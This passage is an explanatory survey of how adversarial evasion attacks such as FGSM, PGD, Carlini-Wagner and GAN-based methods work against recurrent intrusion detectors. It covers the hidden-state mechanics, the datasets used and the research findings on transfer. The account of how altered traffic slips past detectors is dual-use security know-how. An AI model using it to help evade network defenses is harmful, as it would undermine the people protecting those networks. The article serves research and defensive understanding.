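# Why adversarial attacks built for static classifiers transfer poorly to recurrent intrusion detectors

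## How does a recurrent intrusion detector use past traffic?

A network intrusion detection system is software that watches the traffic on a computer network and raises an alert when some of it looks like an attack. The oldest kind, such as Snort, compares traffic with signatures, which are stored patterns of known attacks. Signature matching is accurate on known attacks, but according to the survey *Network Intrusion Detection* (Feng and Sakurai, 2025), it handles three things badly: new attacks, traffic that the attacker has encrypted or re-encoded, and intrusions that unfold in stages, each of which may look harmless alone. For more than two decades, researchers have tried to cover those gaps with neural networks, which learn from examples of traffic instead of relying on stored signatures.

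Most neural intrusion detectors classify each connection by itself. A smaller group are recurrent, meaning they keep a running summary of earlier traffic and use it to classify each new connection. Researchers have many methods for altering an input slightly so that a model misclassifies it, but they developed most of these methods for models without memory. Attacks computed through the recurrent detector itself often succeed, while attacks crafted on another model tend to be much less effective against it. The explanation starts with what the detector's memory holds and how long it lasts.

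### From packets to flows

Computers send data in packets. Each packet has a header, which gives addresses, port numbers and protocol flags, and usually a payload, which holds the content. Encryption now hides much of the payload, so many detectors work from flows instead. A flow is the set of packets exchanged in one connection. Monitoring software identifies a flow by five values its packets share (source and destination addresses, source and destination ports, and protocol) and summarises it in one record. The entries in that record are the flow's features, such as how long the connection lasted, how many packets and bytes went each way, and how long the gaps between packets were. NetFlow is the most common format for these records on working networks. *Temporal Analysis of NetFlow Datasets for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) reports that earlier research datasets in this format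 omit most of the timing features, which handicaps models that look for patterns over time.

A static classifier labels each record with no memory of earlier ones. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual set-up in the research literature, and objects that it treats the sequential steps of an attack as independent. In a port scan, for example, the attacker opens many short connections to find out which ports on a machine answer. Each connection looks unremarkable, and only the relation between the many flows from one source reveals the scan, as *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. The traditional fix is to divide the traffic into fixed time windows, count how many machines or ports each source contacted in each window,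 and give the classifier those counts.

Such counts give even a static classifier some information about past traffic, but an engineer has to choose beforehand how to summarize that traffic. A recurrent network learns how to summarize it.

### The hidden state

A recurrent network reads a sequence one time step at a time. At each step it updates its hidden state, the list of numbers in which it carries forward what it retains from earlier inputs. In the simplest version, the vanilla RNN, the rule is:

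hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ holds the features of the current input, and hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state from the previous step. Training sets the weight matrices W and U, which then stay the same at every step. Most versions also add a constant. The function tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. A last layer turns hₜ into a score, and the detector raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. Since hₜ₋₁ depends on the previous input and on hₜ₋₂, which depends on earlier inputs in the same way, the decision at step t depends on every input since the sequence began.

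In a simplified detector without the squeezing, the state is a single number and each flow has a suspicion score. The new state is 0.8 times the previous state plus the current score, and the detector raises an alert if the new state is above 0.5. After a quiet history, the previous state is 0, so a flow that scores 0.3 brings the new state to 0.3 and passes. If the previous state was 0.5, the same flow brings the new state to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.7, which triggers an alert. A static classifier with the same threshold would pass the flow both times.

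Repeated weak evidence can also raise an alert. When each flow in a run scores 0.3, the state rises to 0.3 and then 0.54, so the second flow raises the alert. When each flow scores 0.1, the state approaches 0.5 but never crosses it. The detector can therefore magnify steady weak evidence up to fivefold, but it still misses runs in which every flow scores 0.1 or less.

Older inputs also count for less, because each input's contribution to the detector's state is multiplied by 0.8 at every step. After four steps 0.41 of it remains, and after eight steps 0.17. A flow that scored 0.5 eight steps ago adds less than 0.09 to the present state.

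Real detectors keep hundreds of numbers instead of one, and the weights in U mix them, so an earlier input can lower the final score as well as raise it. Because of the squeezing, an input's effect also depends on the state when it arrives. The influence of earlier inputs still fades, which makes training difficult. Training sends an error signal backwards through the same steps, and repeated multiplication makes that signal shrink towards zero or grow uncontrollably. Staudemeyer (2015), in *Applying long short-term memory recurrent neural networks to intrusion detection*, says a standard recurrent network can reach back no more than five to ten time steps.

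The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, was designed to solve this problem. Besides the hidden state, it keeps a cell state, which it controls with gates. A gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step from the current input and the previous hidden state. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state to keep, the input gate how much new input to add, and the output gate how much of the cell state to pass to the hidden state. In the toy example, the forget gate would replace the fixed 0.8 with a number that changes with the traffic. It would be close to 1 when the network has learned to keep the stored information and close to 0 when it has learned to discard it. LSTMs can learn links across more than 1,000 steps. The original design had no forget gate, and Staudemeyer explains that on a continuous stream the cell state kept growing until the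 cell no longer worked as a memory.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) does a similar job with only two gates and no separate cell state. One gate sets how much of the old state to keep and how much to replace with a new candidate, and the other sets how much of the old state goes into computing that candidate. Because of the gates, an attacker's change to one input can affect the state for a short or long time, depending on the network's weights and the traffic that follows.

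### A packet at a time, or a flow at a time

Recurrent detectors are of two rather different kinds, depending on what counts as a time step. *Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Parlanti and Catania, 2025), a review of 44 publications, separates models that follow changes within a single flow from models that follow the order of several flows.

Hartl, Bachl and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs*, built a detector that works within a flow, taking one packet per time step. For each packet, a three-layer LSTM receives the ports, the protocol, the packet's length and direction, the time since the previous packet and the TCP flags (markers that open, close and steer a connection), and outputs a prediction immediately. It was no more accurate than an earlier static network. On CIC-IDS2017, a standard dataset, the LSTM labelled 99.7%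 of flows correctly, against 99.8% for the static network. On UNSW-NB15, another standard dataset, it caught 72.6% of attack flows, against 82.9%. But it can raise an alert while the connection is still open, whereas a static classifier of whole flows has to wait until the connection ends.

In the other design, each time step is a whole flow, and the detector reads a window of consecutive time steps. *NetSentry* (Liu and Patras) groups successive flows that share a protocol and a pair of hosts into windows of ten. It clears the queue every 30 seconds and pads any sequence that is still too short. *TEAM* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024), a study of attacks on recurrent detectors, also assumes one flow record per step. Because a port scan is spread over many connections, this kind of detector can notice it, while one whose memory covers only the packets of a single connection cannot.

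How the designer fills the window matters a great deal. If the window takes flows in order of arrival on a busy network, ten steps may hold ten unrelated conversations. *Beyond Model Scaling* (October 2026) compared ways of building sequences for transformers, a newer kind of network that weighs all positions of a sequence against one another instead of carrying a state forward. It found that keeping related behaviour together in the sequence brought larger gains than making the network bigger. Some detectors, including NetSentry, read each window both forwards and backwards, so a flow's label also depends on the flows after it. Parlanti and Catania rule out such models for real-time use.

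A recurrent layer cannot use past traffic if it receives one record at a time and its state is reset before each one. In *On the Evaluation of Sequential Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, Corsini, Yang and Apruzzese (2021) argue that many detectors with recurrent layers neglect the order of the traffic.

### The case for recurrence

Staudemeyer made an early case for using LSTMs in intrusion detection. He trained them on KDD Cup '99, a set of connection records from a 1999 competition, whose attacks fall into four classes. Denial-of-service attacks swamp a service until legitimate users cannot reach it. Probes scan for weaknesses. In remote-to-local attacks, an outsider gains a user's access, for example by guessing passwords. In user-to-root attacks, a user gains administrator access. His best network labelled 93.82% of 311,029 test records correctly, 3,462 more records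 than the competition's winning entry.

The LSTM led the static classifiers by about one percentage point. It caught 99.3% of the denial-of-service records, which make up nearly three quarters of the test set, but only 13 of the 16,347 remote-to-local records. Staudemeyer plausibly explains that floods and scans leave long runs of related records, which an LSTM can connect, whereas remote-to-local and user-to-root attacks mostly leave a single record each. He concludes that the benefit "vanishes" for low-frequency attacks. The KDD records also include statistics about the previous two seconds and the previous 100 connections, so the static classifiers had some information about past traffic too, which may be why the gap was so small.

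Liu and Patras argue that botnets, web intrusions and ransomware end differently but begin much alike, with the attacker gathering information and scanning for a way in. Much of what follows happens inside the victim's machine, where a network monitor cannot observe it. The early stages cross the network, and because automated tools carry them out, they appear as bursts of nearly identical flows. A single quick, completed web request could come from a person or a flooding tool, but ten in a row between the same two hosts are much more likely to come from the tool.

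Their tests support this only in part. They trained detectors on traffic from one network and tested them on traffic from another, scoring them by F1, which combines the share of alerts that were right with the share of attacks caught and runs from 0 to 1. A plain LSTM reading in both directions scored 0.53, and a static network scored 0.54. Their design, which pairs an LSTM with a variant that uses convolutions (small filters that slide along the features), scored 0.93. When they made the payload-related features of the training attacks more varied, the plain LSTM rose to 0.91 and the static network to 0.81. Sequence therefore helped, but it helped the plain LSTM only once shortcuts no longer worked on the training data.

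Slow attacks are the other standard argument for using past traffic. El Mahdaouy and colleagues cite data theft in small portions and beaconing, where an infected machine checks in with its controller at intervals. *A Hybrid CNN-LSTM Intrusion Detection Framework for Cybersecurity* (Debnath and Das, 2026) describes an earlier detector without recurrence that reached 97.1% accuracy on CIC-IDS2017 but did worse on slow denial-of-service attacks, whose flows look harmless individually but form a periodic pattern as a series. The toy example suggests that if unrelated traffic separates the telltale flows by eight steps or more, most of the evidence fades before the next piece arrives, unless the gates retain it or the window separates traffic by host pair.

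The benefit of recurrence varies by dataset. Corsini and colleagues compared an LSTM with a static network on the same flow data. On CIC-IDS2017, both scored above 99.5% F1. On CTU13, which researchers often use to study botnets, the LSTM reached 95.7% and the static network 91.5%. El Mahdaouy and colleagues warn that many gains of this kind disappear when the test traffic must come later in time than the training traffic and no feature uses future data. Recurrence seems to help when an attack leaves many related traces and the dataset preserves them.

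### Three datasets

Studies of attacks on recurrent detectors rely heavily on three public datasets. All three have known flaws.

NSL-KDD has the oldest underlying data. It is based on KDD Cup '99, which came from a 1998 simulation of an air force base's network. Tavallaee, Lu and colleagues found in 2009 that a huge number of the KDD records were redundant, which biases a classifier towards the records that repeat most. NSL-KDD is the cleaned version. Its publisher, the University of New Brunswick, acknowledges that it may not represent real networks well and now lists it as unavailable. FKIE-CAD, a German security research group, recommends in its catalogue using the dataset with reservations, if at all.

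CIC-IDS2017 is more modern. It contains five working days of traffic from a test network, with simulated activity from 25 ordinary users and attacks that include denial of service, password guessing, port scans, web attacks and a botnet. It has more than two million flows, and attacks make up about a quarter of them in the version that Hartl and colleagues extracted. The raw captures are more reliable than the published flow records. Liu and Patras found that the tool that produced those records closed flows too early, which split single connections into fragments and sometimes gave a fragment the wrong label, so they rebuilt the flows from the captures. In a detector that reads flows in sequence, this error also affects neighbouring flows, because a false fragment becomes part of their history. El Mahdaouy and colleagues also report an unrealistic separation in time between attacks and normal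 traffic. A recurrent model could learn from this to expect attack flows near other attack flows, a pattern that may not hold on a live network.

UNSW-NB15 dates from 2015. Its official record, *The UNSW-NB15 dataset* (Moustafa and Slay, 2019), describes 49 features, including the class label, which Moustafa and Slay produced with two traffic-analysis tools and twelve algorithms of their own. The dataset has nine categories of attack, among them exploits, reconnaissance and worms. Attacks are much rarer than in CIC-IDS2017, at about 3.5% of the flows that Hartl and colleagues extracted, and detectors perform worse on it.

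Parlanti and Catania observe that all three datasets are weighted towards the late stages of an intrusion, when the damage is under way. This fits poorly with the argument that recurrent detectors are useful because they catch the early stages.

### Slipping past a detector

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. For an intrusion detector, this is usually traffic that still carries out an attack but that the detector labels normal. Many standard methods use the model's gradient, which shows how a small change to each feature would change the score. Most of them are per-sample attacks, which alter each input separately, without regard to its neighbours in a sequence.

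In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target model's internals and can compute changes to an input directly on it, while a black-box attacker lacks that knowledge. Black-box attackers often train a surrogate model as a stand-in for the real detector, craft adversarial examples against it, and send them to the target. An adversarial example transfers if it succeeds against a model other than the one it was crafted on. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of such attacks, has separate headings for white-box evasion, black-box evasion and transferability. In Liu and colleagues' black-box scenario, the attacker has watched enough traffic to know the features and roughly how many time steps the detector reads, but doesn't know its structure or weights. The surrogate is trained on part of the data, and the target on all of it.

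Studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of altered attack traffic that the detector labels normal. That number means little without the miss rate, the share of unaltered attack traffic that the detector labels normal. Staudemeyer's best network labeled 15,828 of the 16,347 remote-to-local attack records normal, so an attacker who changed nothing would have had a 97% success rate.

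## What do attacks built for image classifiers take for granted?

Most of the attacks that researchers have tried on intrusion detectors come from work on images. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first noticed that a change too small for a person to see could make a neural network give an image a different label. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes a case in which a network mistook a vehicle for an ostrich. Later attacks differ in what they optimise and in how much the attacker has to know, but nearly all treat the input as a single self-contained object.

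### How the attacks work

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. During training, a cost function J measures the network's error, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce it. FGSM leaves the weights alone and changes the input so that the cost goes up:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

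Here x is the original input, y its correct label and θ the network's weights. ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the cost with respect to the input, and the sign function keeps only the sign of each component, so every feature moves up or down by the same amount, ε. If the cost is linear in the input, no other change of at most ε per feature raises it more. The attacker needs the weights to compute the gradient.

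Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such small changes work because networks behave almost linearly and images have many pixels. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, so its score shifts by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of features. If ε is 0.02 and the average size is 0.5, the score shifts by 7.84 for a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit, which has 784 features. It shifts by only 0.41 for a connection record in NSL-KDD, which has 41. Other things equal, an attacker has to change a traffic record much more to get the same effect. On images, the method took little compute, and it raised a network's error rate from under 1% on ordinary digits to 89.4% on altered ones.

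Projected gradient descent, or PGD, also needs the network's weights, but it takes many small steps instead of one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) define a set of allowed changes to an input and use PGD to look for the one that raises the network's error the most. Whenever a step leaves the set, PGD moves the input back to the nearest allowed point. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places but with almost the same error, which led them to conjecture that no method relying only on gradients would do much better.

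FGSM and PGD limit how far the input may move and maximise the error within that limit. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead searched for the smallest change to the input that alters its label. Their method minimises the distance from the original plus a penalty that vanishes once the network gives the label the attacker wants. It is slower than FGSM and assumes complete access to the network. It succeeded on every image against networks trained with defensive distillation, a kind of retraining that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

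Saliency-based selection makes large changes to a few features. Papernot and colleagues compute how strongly each output responds to each feature, rank the features by how far they would push the network towards the wanted label, alter the top ones and repeat the process. On handwritten digits they succeeded 97.1% of the time and changed 4% of the pixels on average. The attacker needs the network's architecture and weights but not its training data. The method as first published also requires a feedforward network, which has no loops, so an attacker targeting a recurrent network must first rewrite its loop as a chain of layers.

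Attacks that use generator networks need the least inside knowledge of the target. *IDSGAN* (Lin, Shi and Xue, 2018), which was designed for traffic from the start, trains a generator to alter attack records and a second network, the discriminator, to imitate the target detector. The detector labels a mixture of normal and altered records, the discriminator learns to reproduce those labels, and the generator learns to produce records that the discriminator classifies as normal. The attacker never sees the detector's weights but has to submit records and read the labels throughout training.

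Lin and colleagues tested this on NSL-KDD against seven detectors, all of them static. The detectors caught 73% to 85% of the denial-of-service records before the attack and less than 2% after it. The results for remote-to-local and user-to-root attacks look just as good but are much weaker evidence, because the detectors caught at most 12.7% of those records before anyone altered them.

### Assumptions that fail for any traffic classifier

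Image attacks let the attacker set every pixel. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020), it is unrealistic to assume an attacker can set every feature of network traffic, since some changes would stop the traffic from working. This matters as much for static classifiers as for recurrent ones. Lin and colleagues held some features fixed for this reason. When they fixed more, the share of altered denial-of-service records that one detector caught rose from 1% to 71%, compared with 77% before the attack.

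Attacks on image classifiers also assume that an altered model input can be turned back into a usable image. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, point out that an image reaches the model through simple numerical pre-processing, so a change to the model's input translates directly into a change to the picture. Someone who alters a flow record still has to find packets that would produce it, and there may be none.

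Attacks built for image classifiers also assume that numerical distance roughly tracks how similar two inputs look to a person. Mądry and colleagues choose their allowed set to capture which images look alike. Carlini and Wagner use standard distance measures, while conceding that none matches human perception perfectly and that other domains need other measures. Modified traffic must instead still form a working connection and still do the attacker's job, and numerical distance is a poor guide to either. Lin and colleagues, for example, encode the protocols TCP, UDP and ICMP as 1, 2 and 3. On that scale UDP is closer to TCP than ICMP is, although switching to either would break a TCP connection. Making a connection last ten times as long is a large numerical change, but the connection may still do the same damage.

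Distance between inputs is even less clearly defined for sequences. Hartl and colleagues observe that a flow is more than its packets' features concatenated. Inserting one packet shifts every later packet by one position, so two nearly identical flows look very different when compared position by position. This problem comes from the data being sequential, whether or not the model has memory.

### Assumptions that fail because of memory

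Attacks built for image classifiers assume that the attacker has the whole input before computing a gradient and that every input is the same size. These assumptions nearly hold for a static flow classifier, which receives a record with a fixed number of entries once the connection is over. They do not hold for a detector that reads packets. Hartl and colleagues note that flows differ greatly in length and that a recurrent network often gives a prediction at every time step. A flow can therefore pass at its fifth packet and trigger an alert at its sixth, so it is unclear what counts as a successful attack. Optimising the whole sequence at once also requires knowing packets that neither side has sent yet. Detectors that read windows of flows pad or cut their input to a fixed size, but the window may contain other people's connections.

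The assumption that the verdict depends only on the altered input fails more directly. In the simplified detector described earlier, the state is 0.8 times the previous state plus the current flow's score, and a state above 0.5 raises an alert. Suppose an attack flow scores 0.6 and a per-sample attack lowers the score to 0.45. A static classifier with the same threshold passes the altered flow, and so does the recurrent detector after a quiet history. But if earlier traffic had left the state at 0.5, the new state would be 0.4 + 0.45 = 0.85, and the detector would raise an alert. To pass, the flow would have to score 0.1 or less. The altered flow therefore evades the recurrent detector only after a quiet history, and the attacker usually doesn't know what traffic the detector has already processed.

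Altered inputs also affect each other. Suppose the attacker sends two flows after a quiet history, each altered to score 0.45. The first brings the state to 0.45 and passes. The second brings it to 0.36 + 0.45 = 0.81 and triggers an alert. A per-sample evaluation would count both as successes, since each flow passes when tested alone. This interaction is central to Liu and colleagues' explanation of why ordinary attacks do badly on recurrent detectors. They also note that it can help the attacker, because an altered flow may change the verdict on an unaltered one that follows it.

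Static classifiers can also have this problem to some extent, because NSL-KDD records include counts of recent connections. IDSGAN can change some of those counts in one record without changing the records they describe, and nothing keeps the records consistent. However, an engineer chose these counts and their definitions are public, whereas a recurrent detector learns its own summary of the past and applies it to every feature.

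An attacker who knows the model can still use its gradient even when these assumptions fail. FGSM applies to a recurrent network whose loss is differentiable and whose inputs are continuous, as Papernot and colleagues showed in 2016. The failed assumptions matter most to attackers who work on records separately or have no access to the detector, and those without access have to rely on transfer.

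### Why examples transfer between image classifiers

Computer security researchers have expected adversarial examples to transfer well. According to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), examples that fool a surrogate will most likely fool the original model as well, even if the two models learned from different datasets. The survey adds that in image work it is easy to find examples that make a second model wrong, but they rarely produce the particular wrong label the attacker chose. This difficulty does not arise for a detector with only two labels, attack and normal, because each input has only one possible wrong label.

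Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer by similarity between models. Networks trained on the same task with similar data learn similar functions, so a direction that raises one network's error tends to raise another's. Adversarial examples also fill broad regions instead of isolated points, so an attacker doesn't need to find the exact direction. Goodfellow and colleagues tested their explanation on altered digits that both the original network and a second model misclassified. The second model gave the same wrong answer as the original network 84.6% of the time when it was a simple linear classifier, and 54.3% of the time when it was a much less linear type of model.

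The linear part of this explanation has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found experimentally that a network is more non-linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one, the opposite of what the explanation requires. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) summarises a rival account, which attributes vulnerability to features that help a network predict the label but that a small change can flip. If two models learn the same fragile features from similar data, one alteration can fool both. The two accounts give different causes of vulnerability, but both attribute transfer to what the models have in common.

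*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) considers two networks that compute the same function but store their intermediate results differently. Any change to the input harms both equally, because they give the same output for every input. A change to intermediate results that harms one network usually fails on the other. If the second network's intermediate results are a random rotation of the first's, the harm that carries over averages zero, and in a layer of 512 numbers its typical size is about 3.5% of the original harm.

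They also trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Attacks that altered the input worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers they had not been built on, while attacks that altered internal layers worked much worse. A recurrent detector's hidden state is also internal, and two detectors may well store the past differently. But an attacker alters the traffic, not the hidden state, so this difference alone doesn't mean that transfer will fail. Attacks should transfer well if the two detectors respond alike to whole sequences, including altered ones, but similar accuracy on ordinary traffic doesn't guarantee that they do.

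In practice, how well adversarial images transfer depends on the attack and on how similar the models are. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, altered 1,000 images using ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and tested them on other models. The table gives the share of these images that each model misclassified.

| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | Three other convolutional networks | Four vision transformers |
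|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 32.8–54.6% | 11.9–19.4% |
| Iterative FGSM | 99.6% | 17.7–36.5% | 7.5–15.7% |
| OPS, a method designed for transfer | 99.8% | 98.6–98.8% | 90.6–97.1% |

Repeating the gradient step made the attack nearly perfect on ResNet-50 but worse on every other network, because the changes fitted ResNet-50 too closely, which Wang and colleagues call overfitting. The older methods, which most intrusion studies borrow, therefore never transferred as well as their reputation suggests, and they transferred worst to different kinds of network. Newer methods transfer far better on images.

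Transfer does not always require a sophisticated attack, though. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), plain PGD transferred about as well as OPS between classifiers trained on adversarial examples. Those classifiers were sensitive to the same parts of an image. Pairs that included an ordinary classifier shared almost no such sensitivity, and attacks transferred poorly between them.

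Evidence on whether attacks transfer between classifiers of network traffic is mixed, even when the classifiers aren't recurrent. In *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, the same altered records fooled several static classifiers. In *Demystifying the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Networks* (2021), examples often failed to transfer. In one set of its tests, examples that fooled one neural network at least 98% of the time fooled another of the same design, trained on a different security dataset, at most 11% of the time. The difference in training data probably accounts for much of that drop. Liu and colleagues' surrogate is far closer to its target because it learns from part of the target's own training data. Judging by the work on images, examples crafted on it should transfer at least in part.

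## Can these attacks be computed through a recurrent model?

Yes, an attacker who has the detector's weights and the traffic it will read can calculate how a change to any packet or flow affects any later verdict, and attacks built on that calculation usually work.

In 2015 it was still an open question whether these attacks could be computed through a recurrent model. Gradient attacks rely on the chain rule, which multiplies the effects of successive layers, and a recurrent network's loop complicates this calculation. Papernot and colleagues studied the problem in 2016.

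### Unfolding

The loop disappears once the calculation is written out for a sequence of known length. In a vanilla RNN that has read three inputs, the hidden state is:

h₃ = tanh(W x₃ + U tanh(W x₂ + U tanh(W x₁ + U h₀)))

This is an ordinary network with three layers. Each layer takes in one new input, and all three share the same weights. Rewriting a recurrent network like this is called unfolding, and a network that reads 40 flows unfolds into 40 layers. Training software already unfolds the network to compute the error signal it sends backwards, so an attacker needs no special mathematics.

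If the state and the input are single numbers, the chain rule gives the effect of the first input on the third state:

∂h₃/∂x₁ = (1 − h₃²) U · (1 − h₂²) U · (1 − h₁²) W

Each factor 1 − h² is the slope of tanh at that step and lies between 0 and 1. Each further step back adds another slope and another U. Papernot and colleagues collect the effects of inputs on outputs in a table with a row for every input step and a column for every output step. In a network that reads only forwards, half of that table is zero, because an input cannot affect an earlier output. The attacker can use the other half to see which early inputs move a given later verdict, and in which direction.

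In the simplified detector used earlier, a change to the first flow's score changes the second state by 0.8 times as much, and a change to the second flow's score changes it by the full amount. The per-sample attack on two flows failed because it ignored the first flow's effect on the second state. An attack computed through both steps would account for it. If both flows scored 0.25, the state would be 0.25 and then 0.45, both below the alert threshold of 0.5, so both flows would pass.

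The recurrent model's memory makes the attack harder here, because the attacker has to change each flow more than they would against a static classifier, but they can still use the gradient to find what to change.

Fading memory usually does little to protect a detector. When the product of slopes and weights shrinks towards zero over many steps, an early input tends to have little effect on the verdict, so an attacker loses little by ignoring it. The LSTM's gates, which preserve the training signal over long stretches, also preserve the attacker's gradient.

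### The film-review test

Papernot and colleagues tested the idea on an LSTM that labelled film reviews positive or negative. The model had a vocabulary of 10,000 words and represented each as a list of 128 numbers. They computed how changing these numbers at each position in the review would affect the output. Because an arbitrary list of numbers does not correspond to any word, they replaced words with others from the vocabulary lying roughly in the direction that would push the output toward the wrong label, until the label flipped.

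The attack worked on all 2,000 training reviews. Reviews averaged 71.06 words, and the attack changed an average of 9.18 of them, or about one in eight. In one case, replacing "I" with "Excellent" at the start of "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" was enough to turn a negative verdict positive. The resulting sentence was not grammatical, and the paper left that problem to later work.

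The test was easier than it sounds. The attacked reviews came from the training set, which the LSTM had partly memorised, since it labelled every training review correctly but only 78.21% of 500 unseen reviews. The paper reports no attack on unseen reviews, about 22% of which the model already got wrong. The model also averaged its internal values over all positions before classifying a review, so a strongly positive word could raise the average directly at its own position, without relying on the LSTM's memory.

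In a second, smaller experiment that bears more directly on memory, Papernot and colleagues trained a vanilla RNN on 100 artificial sequences of ten steps, built so that some outputs depended on inputs one or two steps earlier. Large changes to one value at step 4 and one at step 6 shifted the outputs at steps 5 and 8. The equivalent attack on an intrusion detector would alter one flow to change the verdict on a later one. Papernot and colleagues give a single worked example and no success rate, and neither experiment used network traffic.

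### A detector that reads packets

Hartl and colleagues brought the question to intrusion detection in 2019. With full access to the model, they attacked their packet-reading LSTM on CIC-IDS2017 and UNSW-NB15. They allowed only changes that a real attacker could make without breaking the connection, so they could alter far fewer values than in an image.

They compared FGSM, PGD and a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, all of which computed the gradient through the whole flow. Network delays would disturb the packets' timing before they reached the victim, so the Carlini-Wagner version had to make the detector somewhat more confident that the traffic was benign than was needed to pass. To make the comparison fair, they gave FGSM and PGD the same average size of change that Carlini-Wagner had needed.

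Carlini-Wagner did best, while FGSM was the fastest and did worst. Larger changes hardly improved PGD, so Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about its strength on images did not hold here. Hartl and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method optimises. PGD raises the training loss, which barely responds to small changes when the detector's confidence is very high, whereas Carlini-Wagner uses the raw score from which the detector computes its classification.

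They found adversarial versions of about 80% of attack samples using changes they judged acceptable. That figure depends on the limit they set, because success rose as they allowed the altered flows to differ more from the originals. The attack accounts for nearly all of the 80% on CIC-IDS2017, where the detector's miss rate was 0.9% without it, but for less on UNSW-NB15, where the miss rate was already 27.4%.

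Success also varied with the kind of attack. The detector easily caught one slow denial-of-service attack, but small changes were enough to hide it. It still caught at least 66% of port scans through a firewall, whatever the method. Hartl and colleagues do not explain why, but such scans often consist of only a packet or two, which would leave little to alter.

The detector did not seem to depend on the altered features. Hartl and colleagues trained a version that could cope with missing features, and leaving out any one of the features they had altered lowered its accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Yet changing the same features was enough to reverse most classifications. Checking which features matter for accuracy would therefore mislead a defender about where the detector is weak.

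### The first packets settle the verdict

Hartl and colleagues expected the start of a flow to matter most. As one check, they plotted the detector's confidence after each packet for flows in CIC-IDS2017. For most attack types, confidence was lower during the first couple of packets, then rose close to 1 and stayed there.

Second, they measured how much a single packet could change the detector's prediction at each point in a flow. They ran the detector on the real packets up to that point to give it its normal hidden state. Then they tried a range of values for one feature of the next packet, recorded the detector's confidence for each, and averaged over all flows of the same attack type. In their published example, a slow denial-of-service attack, only the first few packets could change the prediction.

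They conclude that attackers are likely to target the first packets. In the simplified detector, by contrast, a late flow always counts in full. An LSTM can learn to retain a verdict, and this one apparently did. This protects the defender if the early verdict is right, but would help the attacker if it is wrong, because the later packets of an attack might do little to correct it.

The measurement doesn't quite establish that last step. It shows how much a packet affects the verdict at that same packet, after an unaltered history, but doesn't track how long the effect of a change to the first packet lasts. Hartl and colleagues chose this simpler measure knowingly, and note that a feature can influence a decision many steps later. The verdict might also settle early because ports and protocol are the same in every packet of a flow, so the detector has them from the first one. The destination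 port was the only feature whose loss lowered the detector's accuracy by more than 0.3 percentage points.

### Windows of flows

Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI*, attacked detectors that carry memory from one connection to the next. They sorted the flows in TON_IoT, a dataset with normal traffic and nine kinds of attack, by time and by pair of hosts. They trained an LSTM and an otherwise identical GRU on sliding windows of five consecutive flows, giving each window the label of its last flow.

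The LSTM and the GRU both labelled about 96% of unaltered windows correctly. Under FGSM with full access, accuracy fell to 61% for the LSTM and 51% for the GRU. Under the strongest PGD attack, which Maseno and colleagues ran on a subset of the test windows, it fell to 33% and 35%. The LSTM's advantage disappeared under this multi-step attack, and they conclude that testing with FGSM alone makes recurrent detectors look more robust than they are.

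Those figures count every kind of error among ten labels, including a flood mistaken for a port scan, which still raises an alert. The attack pushed each window away from its correct label without aiming for the normal one. The table of results by class implies that few attacks evaded detection under FGSM. For every 100 normal windows in the test set, the LSTM labelled about 3 attack windows normal before FGSM and about 7 after it. However, the paper's text gives different results by class, which would make the second number about 23. Accuracy clearly fell, but this discrepancy leaves the attack success rate unclear.

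The set-up also favoured the attacker. Maseno and colleagues altered the processed numbers that the network reads without checking whether real traffic could produce them. Most flows appear in five overlapping windows, and the attack treated each window separately, so the same flow could have five different alterations at once. No single stream of traffic could contain all five. Maseno and colleagues also assigned the windows to the training and test sets at random, so many test windows shared most of their flows with training windows. This probably raised the accuracy on unaltered traffic.

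### Comparing detectors with and without memory

These experiments show that gradient attacks work on recurrent models, but not whether memory makes the attacks harder, because none of them ran the same attack on a detector without memory. Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, on a different kind of network, the one that connects the electronic units inside a car. Their attacker controls one of those units and sends false messages, such as wrong sensor readings.

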